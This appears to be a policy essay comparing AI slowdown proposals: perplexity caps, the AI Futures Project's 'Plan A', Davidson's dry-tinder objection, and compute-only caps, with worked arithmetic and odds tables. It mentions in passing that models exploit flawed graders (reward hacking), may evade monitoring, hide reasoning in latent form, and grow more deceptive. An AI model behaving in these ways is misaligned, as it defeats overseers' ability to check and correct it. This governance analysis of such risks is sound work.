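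Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure of how advanced a model is. If a better method lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a third of the chips, the model still counts as equally advanced, so a perplexity limit doesn't become outdated the way a compute threshold does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity for this reason. Mowshowitz adds that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens.

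The larger problem is that pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. In *reinforcement learning*, the later stage, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't depend on this stage.

His examples, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), come from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability scale. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly equal pretraining scores but differed by 22 points in capability.

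OpenAI's history is a longer example of the same point. Mowshowitz reads the company's published graph as showing that, apart from GPT-4.5, pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Such a limit would matter more today, because pretraining has improved greatly since GPT-5.3.

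Kaplan also objects that if a rule limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their makers' intentions. The tasks and automatic graders used in reinforcement learning have flaws that a model can learn to exploit. Anthropic uses thousands of these training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

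Nobody has tested how strongly a limit would push developers this way, but they would have a clear incentive, and past gains show that the shift could be worthwhile. It might also affect how well people can read a model's reasoning. A perplexity limit would slow the growth of models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, but more reinforcement learning could give models more control over what they write, as it did with Astra.

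A general hardware slowdown would not push developers from pretraining towards reinforcement learning, because both take a lot of compute. An imposed limit on large computing sites might, because developers could move reinforcement learning to smaller sites. It is easier to spread across scattered machines than pretraining is, as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 showed. A limit on total training compute that counts both stages, as California's threshold does, would prevent this shift, but not a shift to longer inference.

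Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept most of the objections and still favour the proposal. They show that a developer could easily cheat with a model that never used the letter Z, which would be nearly as useful but have infinite perplexity. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the cap. They consider the proposal incomplete for this reason but not harmful, because a first standard would give developers something to extend.

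That seems right if developers do extend it. A limit that still covered only pretraining would give some extra time, but developers would use part of that time for the stage of training that Kaplan considers more dangerous. He also suggests tracking the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about an overhang of unused methods, which developers would discover during the limit and someone could leak or steal. They would therefore limit progress in pretraining methods as well. This limit would be much harder to check than one on chips, because a new method may be a few lines of code, and a researcher can keep it secret without owning any extra machines.

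## Rival plans: should progress come from more chips or from better algorithms?

Governments that wanted AI to advance slowly could restrict better algorithms while letting the chip supply grow, or do the reverse. *AI 2040: Plan A*, probably the most detailed proposal for a slowdown so far, favours more chips. That makes sense only under an agreement that holds back algorithms, and if the agreement collapsed, the extra chips would speed up the race that followed.

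### What Plan A proposes

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about what its authors think governments should do. In the story, developers would build superintelligence around 2030 if they kept racing. The United States and China agree to slow down instead, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

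In *Introducing Plan A*, the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. Mowshowitz predicts in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that most people will discuss only a few points, such as the deal with China and the monitoring of compute. He doesn't list the choice of chips over algorithms, though much of the plan depends on it.

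Plan A is a slowdown in AI without a slowdown in hardware. Under the plan, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to the end of 2033, and about 1.6-fold a year after that. It reaches roughly 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. That averages 2.5-fold a year over the decade, the rate at which AI chip sales have grown since 2024.

The plan restrains software by requiring developers to publish the research and training they do in new data centres, but not their models' weights or their customers' conversations. Governments then decide which published methods are too dangerous to use. Publication also makes inventing a better method less profitable, because rivals can copy it immediately. This deterrent may be weak, and a commenter on the announcement reports that one co-author has conceded that most of the restraint would have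 to come from regulation.

A single country could start with a smaller step. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the example of requiring developers to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research. Since Anthropic uses less than a third of its compute to serve customers, this rule would cut its research compute by roughly 70% without removing any chips.

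AI would still advance quickly under Plan A's slowdown. AI systems would match top human experts in most fields by the mid-2030s, and governments would have to stop their economies from more than doubling each year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group behind the plan, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The group puts the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%.

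### Why its authors want more chips

One reason is that governments can guard chips, while algorithms leak. A co-author estimated how much progress a secret project could pick up if developers published nearly all their research. About 67% of the progress in methods and data would reach it. Progress that comes from training compute is stored in a model's weights, which are easier to protect, so only about 10% of that would leak. The total is

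> share leaked = 67% × share of progress from methods + 10% × share from training compute

If methods and compute contribute equally to progress, about 38% of that progress leaks. The share rises to 61% if methods contribute 90%, and falls to 16% if compute does. These percentages are guesses, but they show why someone whose plan depends on openness would want progress to come from compute.

The other reason is the *safety tax*, the extra resources needed to build AI more safely. Kokotajlo compares it to the price of seat belts and airbags. The standard example is latent reasoning, which may be more efficient than written reasoning but leaves overseers with little to read. Countries could agree to ban it and use more compute to reach the same capability. If written reasoning took ten times the compute, a world with 100 times as many chips could use it and still have the equivalent of ten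 times its original compute. A world with a fixed stock of chips would have to wait for better methods to make up the difference, which would take about two years if methods improved threefold a year.

This hardware-led route may preserve less visibility than the plan assumes. OpenAI's researchers found that models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as their base models improve. A developer that gave up latent reasoning and compensated with a much larger training run could therefore end up with a model that has little need to write its reasoning down. The extra compute would preserve more visibility if developers used it for longer written reasoning, or to run many weaker models that check one another.

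### The dry-tinder objection

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable buildings. The plan stops AI systems from rapidly improving AI software, but meanwhile the world accumulates compute that would make this improvement even faster if it began later. Bostrom described this kind of overhang, but here governments would create it deliberately.

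Davidson assumes that ten times more compute makes a software intelligence explosion five times as fast. If c is the growth in compute since the deal began, then

> speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ c)

With 100 times more compute, the explosion is 5² = 25 times as fast. With 10,000 times more, it is 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. The arithmetic is right given the inputs, but the 2040 figure is very sensitive to them. The plan gives a range for compute growth after 2033, and the resulting speed-up is about 240 at the low end and 1,600 at the high end.

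The fivefold figure matters more, but it is an estimate, because nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. Davidson takes it from the AI Futures Project. Estimates like this come from mathematical models of research much like Whitfill and colleagues'. Another such model gives about fourfold, which its author thought might be too high. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo guessed threefold for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 100 times more compute would make the explosion about ten times as fast.

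A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time no matter how many chips are available. An experiment that needs a week to give a result still needs a week. Suppose such waiting makes up 5% of a year-long explosion, or 18 days, and compute speeds up only the rest:

> duration = 18 days + 347 days ÷ speed-up

The explosion would then take 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. Even a small amount of unavoidable waiting rules out an explosion in a single day and makes the extra compute after 2033 matter much less. But governments would also struggle to respond to a month-long explosion.

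Unused methods would build up alongside unused chips, as in the worst case of the earlier overhang example. Developers would keep publishing methods that governments had banned, and a country that broke the deal could use them all at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try this.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could create a new danger by supplying the missing compute.

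### An assumption that helps and hurts the plan

Plan A depends on compute mattering a great deal, because a lack of compute is what slows secret projects. Its scenario includes a Chinese project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. A commenter asked why such a project would need more than ten years to do what the leaders could have done in one. The authors replied that it would have far less compute.

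The same formula gives the project's speed at a two-hundredth of the compute. The table shows the results for three values of the disputed number.

| Speed gained from ten times more compute | A one-year explosion in 2033 takes | The same explosion in 2040 takes | A secret project with 1/200 of the compute needs, for one year of the leaders' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 3 months | 23 days | 5 years |
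| ×3 | 41 days | 4.5 days | 12.5 years |
| ×5 | 15 days | 14 hours | 41 years |

A low value makes the tinder less dangerous but lets secret projects move faster, and a high value does the opposite. Critics who use the fivefold figure against Plan A must therefore also accept that small secret projects would be nearly harmless, at least until they benefited from leaked methods. Nor can the authors dismiss the tinder by arguing that compute matters little, since secret projects would then move faster.

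A hardware slowdown would directly reduce the compute available for an intelligence explosion. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year from 2030, there would be 58 times as much by 2040, instead of 10,000 times as much. At Davidson's rate, where each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion five times as fast, an explosion in 2040 would be 17 times as fast as one in 2030, instead of 625 times.

### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

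Plan A would make the new data centres easy to destroy, so that if the deal failed, both countries would go back to roughly the chips they had when it began. The United States would build its centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other country could quickly seize them, and both governments would hold kill switches. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without this fail-safe but would be riskier.

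Davidson doubts that a government would trigger the destruction. If the United States cheated, China could trigger it and lose its own data centres too, along with the chip factories and robots that by then produced much of its wealth. It could instead keep them and race. By Davidson's figures, the United States would have 1.75 times as much compute as China in 2040 under the deal, but ten times as much after both sides had destroyed the new centres. Triggering the destruction would therefore weaken China's position in the race, and China would do it only if its leaders still believed that a fast intelligence explosion was too dangerous for anyone to attempt.

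The explosion's speed also affects whether a government can act in time. A government that spends three days deciding would be too late if the explosion takes 14 hours, but not if it takes 41 days.

### Growing through software instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better methods. Much less potential for a sudden jump in capabilities would build up, so a broken deal would be less dangerous and countries would have less reason to fear a surprise.

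He admits two large drawbacks. Developers with a fixed stock of chips would have to become more efficient, possibly by using smaller models with latent reasoning, while under Plan A they could run very large models that write out their reasoning. Better methods would also leak to secret projects. Developers could limit the leaks with tighter security, or by fitting their software so closely to their own hardware that it ran badly on anyone else's. They could also favour scale-dependent innovations, which would help a large legitimate developer more than a small secret one. But researchers can't choose what they discover, and Gundlach and colleagues found only two strongly scale-dependent innovations in over a decade of progress.

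Davidson adds that people will eventually have to learn how to make latent-reasoning systems safe, unless they want to enforce a ban forever. Very capable AI systems that still reason in words would help with that work under Plan A, while the software route would have to rely on weaker ones.

He leans towards starting with software because he thinks it is easier to change course from there. If researchers found that they couldn't make latent reasoning safe, governments could allow new data centres and let progress come from hardware instead. If a country started with hardware and then found that it couldn't verify the deal, it would have to destroy very expensive data centres and factories, which few governments would agree to do.

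This is a good argument, but it leaves out how hard software progress is to undo. Governments can destroy chips, and chips wear out anyway, but nobody can erase knowledge of a published method. Switching to hardware would also take a while, as Davidson concedes, and the software restrictions would have to hold throughout. His argument is strongest early on, when developers have found few dangerous methods and the world has few chips to destroy. He says he is sympathetic to Plan A overall and unsure which route is safer.

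### Plan A*: fewer chips, freer research

Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, prefers a variant called Plan A*. It would heavily restrict the supply of compute and leave algorithms mostly unrestricted, in the expectation that scarce compute would slow algorithmic progress too. The proposer thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A* is the closest of these plans to a plain hardware slowdown.

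The earlier growth rates give a rough check on that figure. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and effective compute would grow 15-fold in each of them, or 3,375-fold in total. If governments froze compute today, better methods would have to supply all of that growth. With methods improving g-fold a year, this would take

> log 3,375 ÷ log g

years. At threefold a year, it takes 7.4 years, a delay of 4.4. At twofold, the delay is 8.7 years. A delay of 15 years requires methods to improve only 1.57-fold a year, and a delay of 30 years only 1.28-fold.

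These lower rates are about what the data and recipe experiments found at small scale, so the claim isn't absurd. But the evidence as a whole suggests progress of two- or threefold a year early in a stall, and AI systems doing the research could push that rate higher. A delay of five to ten years seems easier to defend, though it could be longer if easy ideas ran out. The proposal also allows some growth in compute, which would shorten the delay.

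Another participant would go further by dismantling the supply chain, destroying many existing chips, the factories, and the machines that print the finest circuits. If the deal then failed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. The participant thinks governments are much better at controlling factories than algorithms, which regulators could not slow by more than a factor of two. They imagine an Indian company publishing a vague account of a new training method, which rivals copy, and officials taking months to notice that models have become more deceptive.

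Kokotajlo's group accepts that this might be as good as Plan A. But it worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage if the world had hardly any other compute, whereas it would gain little if compute were plentiful. The critic replied that chips probably break after about five years and that spies would likely uncover the project.

### Critics who would restrict research too

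Limits on compute would fail if somebody found a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. One commenter on the announcement thinks this is likely and calls Plan A's openness a mistake. The commenter would let only researchers with security clearances see advanced work, make it a serious crime to pass that work on, and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. The commenter thinks such controls could last because the US government has long restricted publication on military radar and nuclear weapons.

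The authors object that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. Another reply is that if inspectors from both countries learned of a very efficient method, each government could run it in secret, and the deal would depend on both being too frightened to try.

The likelihood of such a discovery matters more than either reply. A response under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden new designs that need far less compute than frontier systems have been rare. The Transformer's history supports this, since its advantage was modest at small scale and grew with compute. Still, the record covers only the kinds of AI built so far. If a method that needs far less compute does exist, neither a hardware slowdown nor Plan A offers much protection against it.

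### One co-author's odds

One of Plan A's co-authors has put numbers on three of the choices.

| Course taken | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of slowdown through harsh compute caps alone | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are one person's judgements, not the output of a model or data set. The gap between 95% and 50% reflects the belief that what people do during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. Under Plan A, AI systems as good as human experts do enormous amounts of safety research, developers accept the extra work and delay that safety requires, and regulators can see enough to tell safe methods from dangerous ones. Under caps alone, safety researchers face the same limits as everyone else. The co-author also thinks that work on weaker AI may not carry over to later kinds. Researchers who had studied AI safety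 during a pause before the Transformer would have had to discard most of their results.

The 95% also assumes that the deal lasts and that governments run it well. Another member of the team puts the chance that an international slowdown fails or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%. If half of all deals fail completely, and a failure leaves the same 20% chance of a great future as no slowdown, Plan A gives a 57.5% chance (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%) and compute caps give 35%. If the dry tinder made every failure of Plan A a disaster, its chance would drop to 47.5%. Even then, Plan A would beat the caps unless more than about 69% of deals failed.

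The dry-tinder objection cuts Plan A's lead from 22.5 percentage points to 12.5, which isn't enough by itself to change the ranking. Plan A's remaining lead depends on the assumption that a lasting deal would almost always end well. Kokotajlo is less confident and told 80,000 Hours that even under Plan A there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If a lasting Plan A succeeded only 70% of the time, and failure was still always a disaster, it would do no better than the caps.

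For a hardware slowdown, the more relevant comparison is between 50% and 20%. The co-author wants compute to grow under a good deal, but rates ten years of crude limits on compute well above none. The co-author also warns that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run could do net harm. A chip shortage would come without a deal, so developers would keep racing with whatever chips they had and would have few to spare for safety work. But this doesn't strengthen the case for building more chips, because without an agreement to hold back software, developers would use the extra chips to race faster.
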